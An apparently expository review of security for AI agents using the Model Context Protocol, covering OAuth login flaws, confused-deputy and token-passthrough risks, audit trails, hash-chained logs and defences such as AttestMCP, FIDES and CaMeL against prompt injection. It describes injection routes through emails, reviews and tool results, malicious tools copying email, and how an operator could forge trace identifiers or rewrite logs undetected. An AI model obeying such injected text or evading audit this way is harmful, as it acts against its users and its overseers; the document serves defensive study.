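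Which attacks become public depends partly on what researchers can inspect. They can examine a package on npm, but they rarely see a private conversation in which a tool has slightly changed an agent's advice. The known attacks on real users mostly involve stolen credentials and copied emails, perhaps partly because these leave traces that security companies know how to look for.

Many of the companies that report incidents also sell protection against them. KIberblick describes Forever Security's report as partly advertising, and Koi and Invariant Labs promoted their own products in their disclosures. Other companies can check the malicious code, as they did with the February worm, so there is little reason to doubt that the code existed. Estimates of the number of victims are harder to check, so they deserve more caution.

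Counting CVE numbers would not reliably show how often agents come to harm either. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE number, even though real attackers used the package, while OX's complaint about a single design choice led to nine CVE numbers. Estimating the rate of harm would also require knowing how many agents used third-party tools over the same period without an incident.

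## Authentication, delegated identity and audit trails

In the GitHub demonstration, the agent published private data with a valid credential, so GitHub had no reason to refuse the request. Authentication establishes which party presented a credential, but not whether that party's text is trustworthy or whether the user wanted the request. A malicious server can pass every login check and still return a poisoned result, and a legitimate agent can present its user's token while following instructions from a web page.

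According to the NSA, MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In its post *Back to the Future*, NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such tokens and fixed API keys don't prove identity. A request made with a stolen token therefore looks the same in a log as one from the rightful client. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession as a remedy, which requires the client to also prove that it holds a matching secret key.

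### How a client gets a token

Suppose Ruth, a piano teacher, asks an agent to move Thursday's lesson to Friday. The agent calls a scheduling server, which changes entries in a separate calendar service. If the scheduling server requires a login, the authorisation specification from Model Context Protocol leads to roughly these steps:

1. The client contacts the scheduling server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorisation server, the service that logs users in and issues tokens.
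2. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorisation server.
3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the login page in Ruth's browser. Its request contains a value derived from the secret and, in a field called `resource`, the address of the scheduling server.
4. Ruth logs in and consents to the access.
5. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client checks which authorisation server the code came from, if the response includes that information.
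6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, and names the scheduling server again.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the scheduling server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this server.

The one-time secret is part of a method called PKCE. A thief who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it without the secret, which never passed through the browser.

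The `resource` field, defined in the RFC 8707 standard, makes it possible to limit a token to one named server, which is called audience binding. A hostile scheduling server might try Ruth's token on the server that holds her invoices, but the invoice server would reject it because the token names a different server.

Audience binding depends on the authorisation server. Clients must send the field whether or not the authorisation server supports it, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* describes a benefit only when it does. An individual draft, IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), says a client has no practical standard way to confirm that a new token is valid for the intended server. The draft proposes that the authorisation server name the intended server in its reply. Until authorisation servers do this, the check in step 7 matters most, and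 the client can't see whether the intended server performs it.

A token's permissions can also grow. If Ruth later asks the agent to email her pupils, the server can refuse and list the extra permission needed. The client should then request a new token with the old permissions and the new one. This spares Ruth repeated logins, but a long task can end with a much more powerful token than any single step required. Under the specification, clients should request only the permissions they need, but it doesn't define when they should give them up.

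All of this is optional, so a remote server can comply with MCP and have no login at all.

### Flaws in deployed login systems

Zhou and colleagues, who found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested, confirmed 325 flaws in total. The most common ones concern the return address, where the authorisation server sends the one-time code:

- 114 servers let an anonymous program register any return address.
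- 81 accepted login requests without PKCE or with a weaker form of it.
- 72 didn't show the user the return address before asking for approval.
- 28 accepted a return address that differed from the registered one, 15 of them even on an entirely different domain.
- 6 accepted the same one-time code twice.

The first and third flaws together let an attacker register a program, persuade a user to open its login link and receive the code. The attacker then holds a valid token, and the server logs the attacker's actions as the user's. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real accounts, to avoid harming anyone.

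The 96% rate for unrestricted return addresses applies only to MCP servers with automatic registration, because the flaw can't exist without it and the study sampled no other servers. Of 2,428 servers, 1,118 (46%) offered automatic registration. Zhou and colleagues write that all 1,118 OAuth servers in their data offered it, but they had selected those servers for that feature. Their tests didn't cover audience checks or token passthrough, so the study doesn't measure how often servers skip step 7.

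MCP requires the client to use PKCE and to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it. But an attacker who writes the login request can leave PKCE out, so the protection works only if the authorisation server refuses requests without it.

### The confused deputy

Ruth's scheduling server connects many applications to one outside service. The Model Context Protocol's official security guidance describes how such a server can become a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks it.

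The scheduling server uses the same client ID with the calendar service whichever application is making the request. When Ruth first connects, the calendar service asks her to let the scheduling server use her calendar, and stores a cookie in her browser to record her consent. An attacker then registers another application with the scheduling server and persuades Ruth to open a link. The calendar service recognises the client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The attacker's application receives access to Ruth's calendar through the scheduling server, although she never agreed to that application.

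To prevent this, the scheduling server must get the user's consent for each application on its own consent page before it sends the user to the calendar service. The page must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and its return address. The server must also keep a list of the applications each user has approved. An attacker can choose a familiar name for an application, so the return address is probably more useful than the name for users who read it.

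An agent can become a confused deputy without any flaw in the login system. If an email from a stranger causes Ruth's agent to delete a lesson, the agent acts for the stranger with Ruth's authority. A list of approved applications doesn't prevent this, because Ruth approved the agent.

### Token passthrough

With token passthrough, Ruth's application might obtain a token for the calendar service and give it to the scheduling server, which would send it unchanged to the calendar service. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them and from passing on tokens they receive from clients. To use the calendar service, the scheduling server must obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

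Token passthrough is tempting because it saves the developer from building a login system. Official guidance lists several risks. Passthrough can bypass any limit the calendar service sets on the number of requests each program can make. The scheduling server may be unable to read the token, so it can't tell its own clients apart. An attacker with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay. Passthrough also makes investigations harder, a less obvious problem that is easiest to see in the calendar service's log.

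### Four versions of one log entry

Suppose the agent deletes Ruth's lesson instead of moving it. Ruth says she never asked for a deletion, and an investigator opens the calendar service's log. The entry depends on which credential the scheduling server used.

| Credential | User in the log | Program in the log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all users | None | Scheduling server | Ruth, her application and the agent |
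| Passed-through token | Ruth | Ruth's application | The scheduling server and the agent |
| Separate token for the calendar service | Ruth | Scheduling server | Ruth's application and the agent |
| Delegated token with a full chain | Ruth | Scheduling server, acting for Ruth's agent | The reason for the deletion |

With a shared key, the investigator has to ask the scheduling server's operator which user was involved and rely on the operator's own log, which is weak evidence if the server is hostile.

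The passed-through token produces a worse log entry because the entry looks complete. It names Ruth and an application she uses, so an investigator might stop there. If the scheduling server had made the deletion on its own, the log would still attribute it to Ruth and that application. The network address might reveal the server, but only if the calendar service records addresses and the investigator knows which ones to expect.

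MCP requires a separate token, which puts the right server in the log but doesn't identify the agent. If an agent deletes something, the log entry looks the same as if the user had pressed a "delete" button in the same application.

The delegated token relies on RFC 8693, a 2020 OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another. The scheduling server presents the token it received and requests a new one for the calendar service. The new token can have a subject field, `sub`, which names Ruth, and an actor field, `act`, which names the party acting for her. Actor fields can be nested, so the token can record that the scheduling server acted for an agent that acted for Ruth. Under the standard, a service considers only the latest actor when deciding whether to allow a request, and earlier actors are included for information.

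RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that the calendar service's log will identify the agent, because the standard allows impersonation as well as delegation, and an impersonation token names only the user. To name the agent, the authorisation server needs a reliable identity for it, which MCP's core rules don't provide. The calendar service must also trust the token's issuer and log the whole delegation chain.

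A server can misuse a valid token by attaching it to the wrong person's request. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation for later tool calls regardless of who is calling. If Ruth logged in first and a colleague then deleted something through the same server, the calendar service could log the deletion under Ruth's name.

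The four entries don't show why the agent deleted the lesson. Ruth may have phrased her request badly, the model may have made a mistake, or an email may have contained a hostile instruction. The delegated token at least lets an investigator trace the deletion to the agent, whose host may have kept the text the model read.

### How the rules tightened

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where a login seemed unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues trace its early rules, and the project's changelogs cover the later ones.

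| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for logins over HTTP, with PKCE for clients |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the target server when they request a token, and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become a recommended way to register, and servers can request further permissions during use |
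| June 2026 | Enterprise-managed authorisation becomes a stable extension |
| July 2026 | Clients must check an issuer's name if they receive one, and the older automatic registration becomes deprecated |

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made the most important change for tool security by adding rules on an access token's audience, the server the token is intended for. According to the changelog, the change is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Before then, a server could receive a token that also worked on other services without either side breaking an MCP rule on audiences.

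The July 2026 issuer check addresses a mix-up attack. One client may connect to dozens of servers, each with its own authorisation server. A hostile authorisation server may trick the client into sending it an authorisation code issued by an honest one. Under RFC 9207, the honest authorisation server includes its issuer name with the code. The client records the expected issuer before opening the browser, so it can compare the two names and stop if they differ.

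The rule is incomplete because authorisation servers are encouraged, but not required, to include their names in responses. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the name if it is present. If it is missing, the client must reject the response only if the authorisation server had advertised that it would send one. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision. July's rules also forbid a client to reuse the ID and secret from one authorisation server with another, which limits the damage if a server switches to a new authorisation server.

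Client metadata documents replace a weak form of registration in which an unknown program could send its details to the authorisation server and receive an ID. Now the program's ID can be the web address of its metadata document, where the authorisation server finds the program's name and return addresses. A stranger can't easily put such a document on a well-known company's website, so the domain is some evidence of who made the program.

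An authorisation server has weaker evidence of a program's identity when the program runs on the user's own computer. The return address for such programs is usually "localhost", which means the same machine, and another program on that machine might receive the authorisation code instead. According to the official rules, metadata documents alone can't prevent this. Authorisation servers must show the return address's hostname and should add a warning for localhost, but 60.5% of the servers Zhou and colleagues tested showed users no return address.

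Metadata documents also introduce a small risk because the authorisation server must fetch an address supplied by a stranger, who could point it to a private page inside the company's network. Clients face a similar risk in step 1 of the login, where a hostile server can choose the addresses they look up. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses in both cases. The standard is also still changing. For its next release, Model Context Protocol has already moved from version 00 of the underlying draft to version 03.

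Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that the July changes introduce no new concepts and mainly apply established OAuth practice to MCP. This seems right, and it is an advantage because many companies already have staff and software for OAuth. It also limits what the changes can achieve, because OAuth's designers wanted to control which program could reach which data and had no reason to consider whether a program might change its behaviour after reading a calendar entry.

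### Letting an employer decide

In the standard authorization flow, each user approves each server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), which announces the stable extension, describes the drawbacks for companies: employees have to connect each service separately, security teams can't enforce a common policy, and someone may link a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

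The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles its logins. If Ruth worked for a music school, she would log in to her application once, through the school. The application would then ask the identity provider for access to the scheduling server. If the school's policy allowed it, the provider would return a short-lived signed statement. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes this as a statement that this user may reach this server through this client. The application would exchange the statement for an access token, and Ruth would not see a consent page for the scheduling server.

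*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft that builds on RFC 8693, defines the signed statement. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and VS Code also supports it. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

Fewer consent pages should reduce careless clicking, but they also give the user one less chance to notice an unfamiliar server, so the quality of the company's list of approved servers matters more. An administrator who approves a hostile server can connect it to everyone in the company at once.

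The "one auditable trail across every connector" that the announcement promises covers decisions about access. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documents a sequence in which the identity provider acts before the client receives its token and takes no part in later tool calls. The school's record would therefore show that Ruth's application was allowed to use the scheduling server on Thursday, but it would not show the deletion.

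For the same reason, I doubt the documentation's claim that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately. The identity provider can stop signing new statements, but a token the client already holds would presumably keep working until it expires, unless the provider has another way to alert the server. MCP recommends short-lived tokens, which would shorten the delay.

The signed statement names the user and the client (here, the application). It would not distinguish between two agents inside the same application, even if only one of them reads email from strangers.

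### An identity for the agent

Standards bodies are working on this missing identity but have so far produced more questions and drafts than finished rules. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plans in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to trace actions back to a human authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny them.

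They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, which matters a good deal for investigations. With a fixed identity, Ruth's deletion might be logged under "scheduling assistant", along with thousands of harmless actions by the same agent. A separate identity for each task would let investigators go straight to the conversation in which something went wrong, but administrators would have far more identities to issue and cancel.

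The proposed project would also track where an agent's instructions and data came from. Of its five areas of interest, this is the most relevant to context integrity, because it could connect the deletion to the email. The project would sensibly start with agents inside companies, but leaving out agents from untrusted outside sources postpones work on the case where a false identity is most likely.

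*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a "potential" project and lists a draft project description as future work.

NIST's *Back to the Future* draws on those responses and takes firmer positions. It argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It criticises the common practice of giving an agent a person's password or running it under that person's account, because the agent can then impersonate the user. According to the post, consumer products will probably be harder to fix than company systems. A shop can't easily distinguish a customer from the customer's agent if both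 log in with the same password, and work on separate credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

The post also warns against using human approval to fill the gap. If a user approves every request without reading it, the recorded approvals show very little about consent. This weakens both the safeguard and the log, since an investigator would normally treat a recorded approval as strong evidence.

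An IETF draft proposes "transaction tokens" that would carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of services and agents. A mechanism like this could preserve the user's identity, which A2A loses between delegation steps. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a group for AI identity, whose threat-modelling subgroup wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). According to Zhou and colleagues, the foundation has identified two unsolved problems: how to handle agents that delegate to further agents, and how to reduce permissions at each step.

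Giving each agent its own identity helps only if each agent also has its own permissions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from government agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. The guidance describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. A fraudulent payment logged under an agent's own identity looks normal if that agent is allowed to approve payments.

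### What to record

The NSA asks organisations to log every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint) of the result. It also wants a sequence of actions that investigators can follow across sessions, and alerts for events such as repeated requests and failed authorisations.

If the scheduling server's operator later denies what the server sent, an investigator can hash a saved copy of the result and compare it with the hash in the log. But the text is the most important evidence of why an agent acted, and nobody can recover it from the hash alone. An organisation that keeps only hashes may be able to show that a result was unusual without learning what it contained.

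Keeping the text of tool calls in logs is risky because results may contain medical records or private messages, and parameters may contain passwords. NIST notes that credentials often lie unprotected in logs, and according to MCP's rules, a thief can use a logged token to make requests that look legitimate. It is safer to replace the token in the log with a record of who held it, which server it was for and an identifier that can't serve as a credential. A complete log needs at least as much protection as the systems it describes.

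Trace identifiers can connect the separate logs. The Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement gives standard names for them, including `traceparent`. In Ruth's case, the investigator could search for one identifier and find her request in the host's log, the tool call in the scheduling server's log and the deletion in the calendar service's log.

A trace identifier works only if every party passes it on. A hostile scheduling server could drop it, or attach it to a deletion that the agent never requested. The false deletion is more dangerous because the calendar service's entry would seem to follow from Ruth's request. The identifier isn't a credential, and the calendar service can't check that it belongs with the deletion. The host's log could expose the deception if it showed that the agent had asked the server to move the lesson, not delete it.

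### Hash-chained logs

An investigator also needs to know whether someone has edited the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' actions from outside the host, uses a common method called a hash chain. Each entry has a number and contains the hash of the entry before it. With *e* for the content of an entry and *h* for its hash, the rule is:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

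SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose entry 42 records the deletion of Ruth's lesson. If someone later changes "delete" to "move", the hash of entry 42 no longer matches its content. If that person recalculates the hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 43. Removing entry 42 leaves a gap in the numbering and breaks the link to entry 43. The verification software in *aiAuthZ* recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

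Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can change an entry without detection by recalculating the hash of every later entry. Deleting only the newest entries is even easier, because the rest of the chain remains valid. To expose either change, the operator must regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter, such as a public log or locked storage. This practice, called anchoring, protects only the entries before the most recent anchor, so an operator who anchors once a day could still rewrite up to a day of activity.

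Where to keep the anchor depends on whom the investigator distrusts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log inside an organisation may show tampering but still leaves everyone dependent on that organisation. If Ruth suspects a dishonest employee at the scheduling company, locked storage controlled by another department may be enough. If she suspects the company itself, the anchor has to be outside it. *A Black Box* and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) both propose a blockchain, but any independent record that nobody can change without detection would serve the same purpose.

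The chain adds little delay. In *AuditWeave* (2026), a test on one processor core recorded about 44,600 events a second, or roughly 22 microseconds each. This was 93 times slower than adding the same events to an ordinary list in memory. But a step in an agent's work typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and the chain would add only about 0.2% to a step of 10 milliseconds. The test kept the best of several runs and compared only the time taken to record events. Anchoring would add more overhead, although a system can do it in the background. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar design target of less than a millisecond per event.

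A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Suppose the scheduling server asks for confirmation of a deletion, and carelessly written client software answers "yes" without showing Ruth the question. Entry 41 then records that Ruth confirmed the deletion, and every later check will find the entry intact. If an administrator corrects the entry in place, the check will report tampering. The right remedy is to add a new entry that explains the error, but an investigator who searches only for confirmations could easily miss it.

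Signatures have the same limit, since a program can sign a false entry. An intact chain may even mislead a court or a manager who takes "tamper-evident" to mean "true".

A hash chain can't show events that were never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder. A tool that sends a hidden copy of an email, as postmark-mcp did, would leave an intact chain of successful calls. The same paper reports that an IETF draft defines a hash-chained audit format for agents but includes no evaluation. A shared format would make it easier to compare logs from different companies, which is one of the few ways to catch a false entry. For example, if the host's log shows a request to move a lesson and the server's log shows a request to delete it, at least one of them is wrong.

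Privacy rules can remove the evidence needed for such a comparison. In *aiAuthZ*, the system erases the encrypted content of log entries after a retention period but keeps their hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain remains valid. If Ruth noticed the missing lesson after that, the operator could still prove from the log that her agent had permission to delete it, but the email that caused the deletion might be gone.

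## Tests of defences that protect the agent's context

Audit trails help investigators after an agent has acted. Other defences limit what hostile or falsely attributed text can make an agent do.

Some of these defences guarantee a specific property, for example that a tool's definition is still the one the user approved. As long as the defence's assumptions hold, an attacker can't break that guarantee by rewording the attack. Scanners and trained models only make attacks less likely to succeed, so their test results depend heavily on which attacks the researchers tried.

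### Fingerprints of approved tools

Suppose a restaurant's server offers a tool called `cancel_booking`, with the description "Cancels a booking after the guest confirms." When the user approves the tool, the host calculates a hash of the definition, say `7c1e`, and stores it with the approval. A month later the server sends the description "Cancels a booking before the guest confirms." Only one word is different, but the new hash is `b204`. Because the hashes don't match, the host withholds the tool from the model, shows the user both versions and asks for fresh consent. (These hashes are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.)

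This check needs no AI model and takes almost no time. It catches any change, but only in the text it covers. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing each tool's description and input schema. But a definition can also contain annotations, and instructions placed there succeeded in 24.3% of their tests, so it would be safer to hash the whole definition. The host also has to keep the hashes between sessions, because the frameworks in their study fetch the tool list at most once per session. A hash deleted at the end of a session would never be compared with a later one.

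Few products seem to make this check. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users to changed definitions, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared them. One exception is MCP-Scan, a security scanner that can "pin" trusted tools, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about weaknesses in tool handling to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that protection against silent changes should come from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a client shouldn't rely on a hostile server to announce its changes, but a host can calculate a hash without any announcement. Calls can also be hard to review. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt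 Injection* notes that Claude Desktop and Cline show users all of a call's inputs, but users have to scroll sideways to read long ones.

The other companies that replied mostly placed the responsibility elsewhere. LangChain said that its library should pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind Haystack, said that their software treats MCP servers as trusted, though deepset agreed to explain this more clearly in its documentation. That trust is reasonable for a company that has checked every server it uses, but many users install servers that nobody has checked.

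A fingerprint can't show whether the approved text was safe. If a tool is hostile from the start, the host stores the hash of its hostile definition. This would have happened in most of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios. They did not test change detection separately.

The hash also stays the same when only the server's code changes. Shen and colleagues count several such cases as silent tool changes, including a backdoor behind an unchanged interface and a harmful update to a package the server depends on. The check doesn't cover hostile results either, because a search tool is supposed to return different text each time.

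The main cost is extra consent requests, mostly for honest updates, since developers of active servers change their tools often.

### Signed tool definitions

A hash shows that a definition hasn't changed since the user approved it, but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that tool providers sign their definitions and give every change a new version number. The client first checks the signature with the provider's public key. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

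- If the tool is new, the client asks for approval.
- If the version number is higher, it asks again.
- If the version is the same but the content has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, a policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

If an outsider edits a tool definition, the definition fails the signature check. The check for changed content under the same version number therefore mainly catches providers who change and sign a definition without updating its version number, or attackers who do the same with a stolen provider key.

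Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one, and they say that their scheme counters it. Signatures work well against imitation because the impostor can't sign with the real provider's key, but they don't help against a provider that signs its own hostile instructions.

The signed definition can also include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests its program accepts. The hash reveals some changes on the server. But in the paper's example of a silent change, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information, which it could do without any change to the definition or the contract. A sandbox that denies the tool access to those documents would be more useful, and the NSA recommends restricting tools in this way.

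Bhatt and colleagues published working code to show that the scheme is feasible, but they give no attack success rates or measured delays. They expect that providers will find keys and permissions complicated to manage, and that users will need clear explanations when a tool asks for approval again. Many providers and clients would need to support the scheme before it could protect most users.

### Signed messages

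The NSA recommends signing MCP messages themselves, giving them expiry times, and protecting against replay, in which someone resends a valid message. MCP itself provides none of these.

Suppose the agent asks the restaurant's server to charge a £50 deposit. The message includes a timestamp, a number the client will never reuse, and a signature covering all of its contents. If someone changes £50 to £500, the signature no longer matches. If someone resends a copy of the message, the server rejects it because the number has already been used. If the message arrives hours late, it has expired.

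These checks show that the holder of a particular key sent this message recently and that nobody altered or repeated it, but not that the user wanted to pay a deposit. If the agent requested the payment because of an instruction in a poisoned restaurant review, the message would pass every check.

The NSA reports no tests of this advice. Maloyan and Namiot's proposal, AttestMCP, includes a version of it in which each message is valid for 30 seconds. They call its authentication codes signatures, but the codes are HMACs, which rely on a secret that the client and the server share. An HMAC can assure the client that a message came from the server, but it can't prove this to an investigator, because the client could have produced the same code. Such proof would require a signature that only the server can make.

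The calculations were fast in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, with median times of 0.3 milliseconds to calculate a code and 0.1 milliseconds to check and store the single-use number.

### Origin labels and isolation between servers

AttestMCP combines these message checks with three other measures. Certificates state which features a server may use, sampling requests carry a label showing which server wrote them, and data can pass from one server to another only with the user's permission. Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attack scenarios with the extension in place:

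| Route of the attack | Standard MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Content the agent retrieves | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another server's tools | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message when the client had to check a new certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already checked it. A model usually takes at least half a second to respond, so few users would notice the delay.

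The security figures are less convincing. Maloyan and Namiot also measured how three levels of isolation affected attacks between servers and the agent's ordinary work:

| Isolation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user by default, so its result for attacks between servers should be about 31.7%. The paper instead reports 8.7%, the figure for the strict setting. Labels and message checks might have reduced the 31.7% further, but the paper doesn't report this, and the exact match suggests that the two settings were mixed up. The evidence doesn't support combining the 8.7% with the default setting's 87.4% task completion rate.

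This also casts doubt on the overall 12.4%. The simple average of AttestMCP's four results is 13.2%. Replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise it to 18.9%. This correction is rough because the paper's weighting is unknown, but 18.9% would still be a large improvement over standard MCP.

For most agents, asking the user seems a better trade-off than strict isolation. Compared with no isolation, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 29.6 percentage points and the share of tasks completed by 6.8 points. Strict isolation reduced successful attacks by another 23 points, but completed tasks fell by a further 25.6 points. However, asking the user depends on careful approval, which Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests is uncommon.

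Maloyan and Namiot evaluated AttestMCP's measures together, so their tests don't show which one helped most. The large drop in attacks in retrieved content is especially hard to explain, since an honest server would correctly sign a poisoned web page. Perhaps many of these attacks needed a second server to finish, and isolation stopped them there. The researchers also tested a simpler measure, a sentence in the system message telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. It had a smaller effect, reducing attacks between servers from 61.3% to 47.2%.

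Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who tried to defeat AttestMCP itself, and they used models from 2024. The extension would also need organisations to issue certificates and withdraw them quickly when something went wrong. During the transition, clients would by default accept servers without certificates after a warning, so users would get little protection until most servers had adopted the extension.

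Companies can isolate servers without changing the protocol. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that, for example, public weather data and medical records are in separate zones. It also recommends filtering outgoing connections. If the agent that reads strangers' messages has no access to medical records, a hostile message can't make it reveal them, and nobody has to approve each transfer. But some useful tasks need both kinds of data.

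### Separating plans from untrusted data

Information-flow control labels data by its source and uses the labels to decide which actions an agent may take. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules, so the model doesn't have to detect an attack.

Several of these systems are based on the "dual-LLM pattern", a design from the programmer Simon Willison that Garby (2026) describes in *The LLMbda Calculus*. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the data but can't call tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. An interpreter checks where each value came from before a tool can use it.

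Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, is more flexible. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants the agent to send it to her manager:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. Strangers can write emails, so FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
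2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable.
4. FIDES checks that the planner chose this call without reading untrusted text, and allows it.

Labels combine in a fixed way. If T means trusted and U means untrusted, anything that draws on both is untrusted:

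T ⊔ U = U

For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only people on both lists may read a text based on both:

{Ana, Ben, Cai} ∩ {Ben, Cai, Dee} = {Ben, Cai}

In the email example, an instruction in one of the emails can't make the agent send the mailbox to a stranger, because the planner never reads that instruction. But it could cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, which the manager would then receive from the user's account. FIDES protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the text it sends is accurate. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer send summaries of strangers' emails.

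Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data. If the user says "add any meeting request to my calendar", the planner must know whether there is one. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions. Garby points out that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions.

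#### What the guarantee costs

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none with its rules on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers rejected them after checking by hand. One reason for rejecting such cases was that the attack changed only the agent's text, so a count of zero doesn't mean that hostile data had no effect.

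The agents' success at their ordinary tasks, with no attack under way, shows the cost:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES beat an ordinary agent under the same rules by about eight points. But a user who currently has no such rules would compare FIDES with an ordinary agent without them, and FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 points lower than that agent's. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with rules rose to 16 points.

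CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less than FIDES does. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack covered by CaMeL's assumptions succeeded. These results come from OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so they don't show that CaMeL's design is better than FIDES's.

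CaMeL did very badly on harder tasks. The benchmark in *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, and nearly all the defences that had excelled on older benchmarks struggled with it. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), no attacks on CaMeL succeeded there with any model, but CaMeL also completed no tasks, and an agent that does nothing would get the same results. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each environment, so better rules might have produced a better result.

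Task design probably matters too. *AutoDojo* classes only 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified. In the others, the request doesn't specify which action to take or leaves out some of its details. Such requests are difficult for a system that fixes its plan before reading any data.

#### Fewer requests for approval

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair because real products often ask users to approve important actions. They built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner is given the security rules and searches for a plan that satisfies them. They then counted how often each agent needed human approval.

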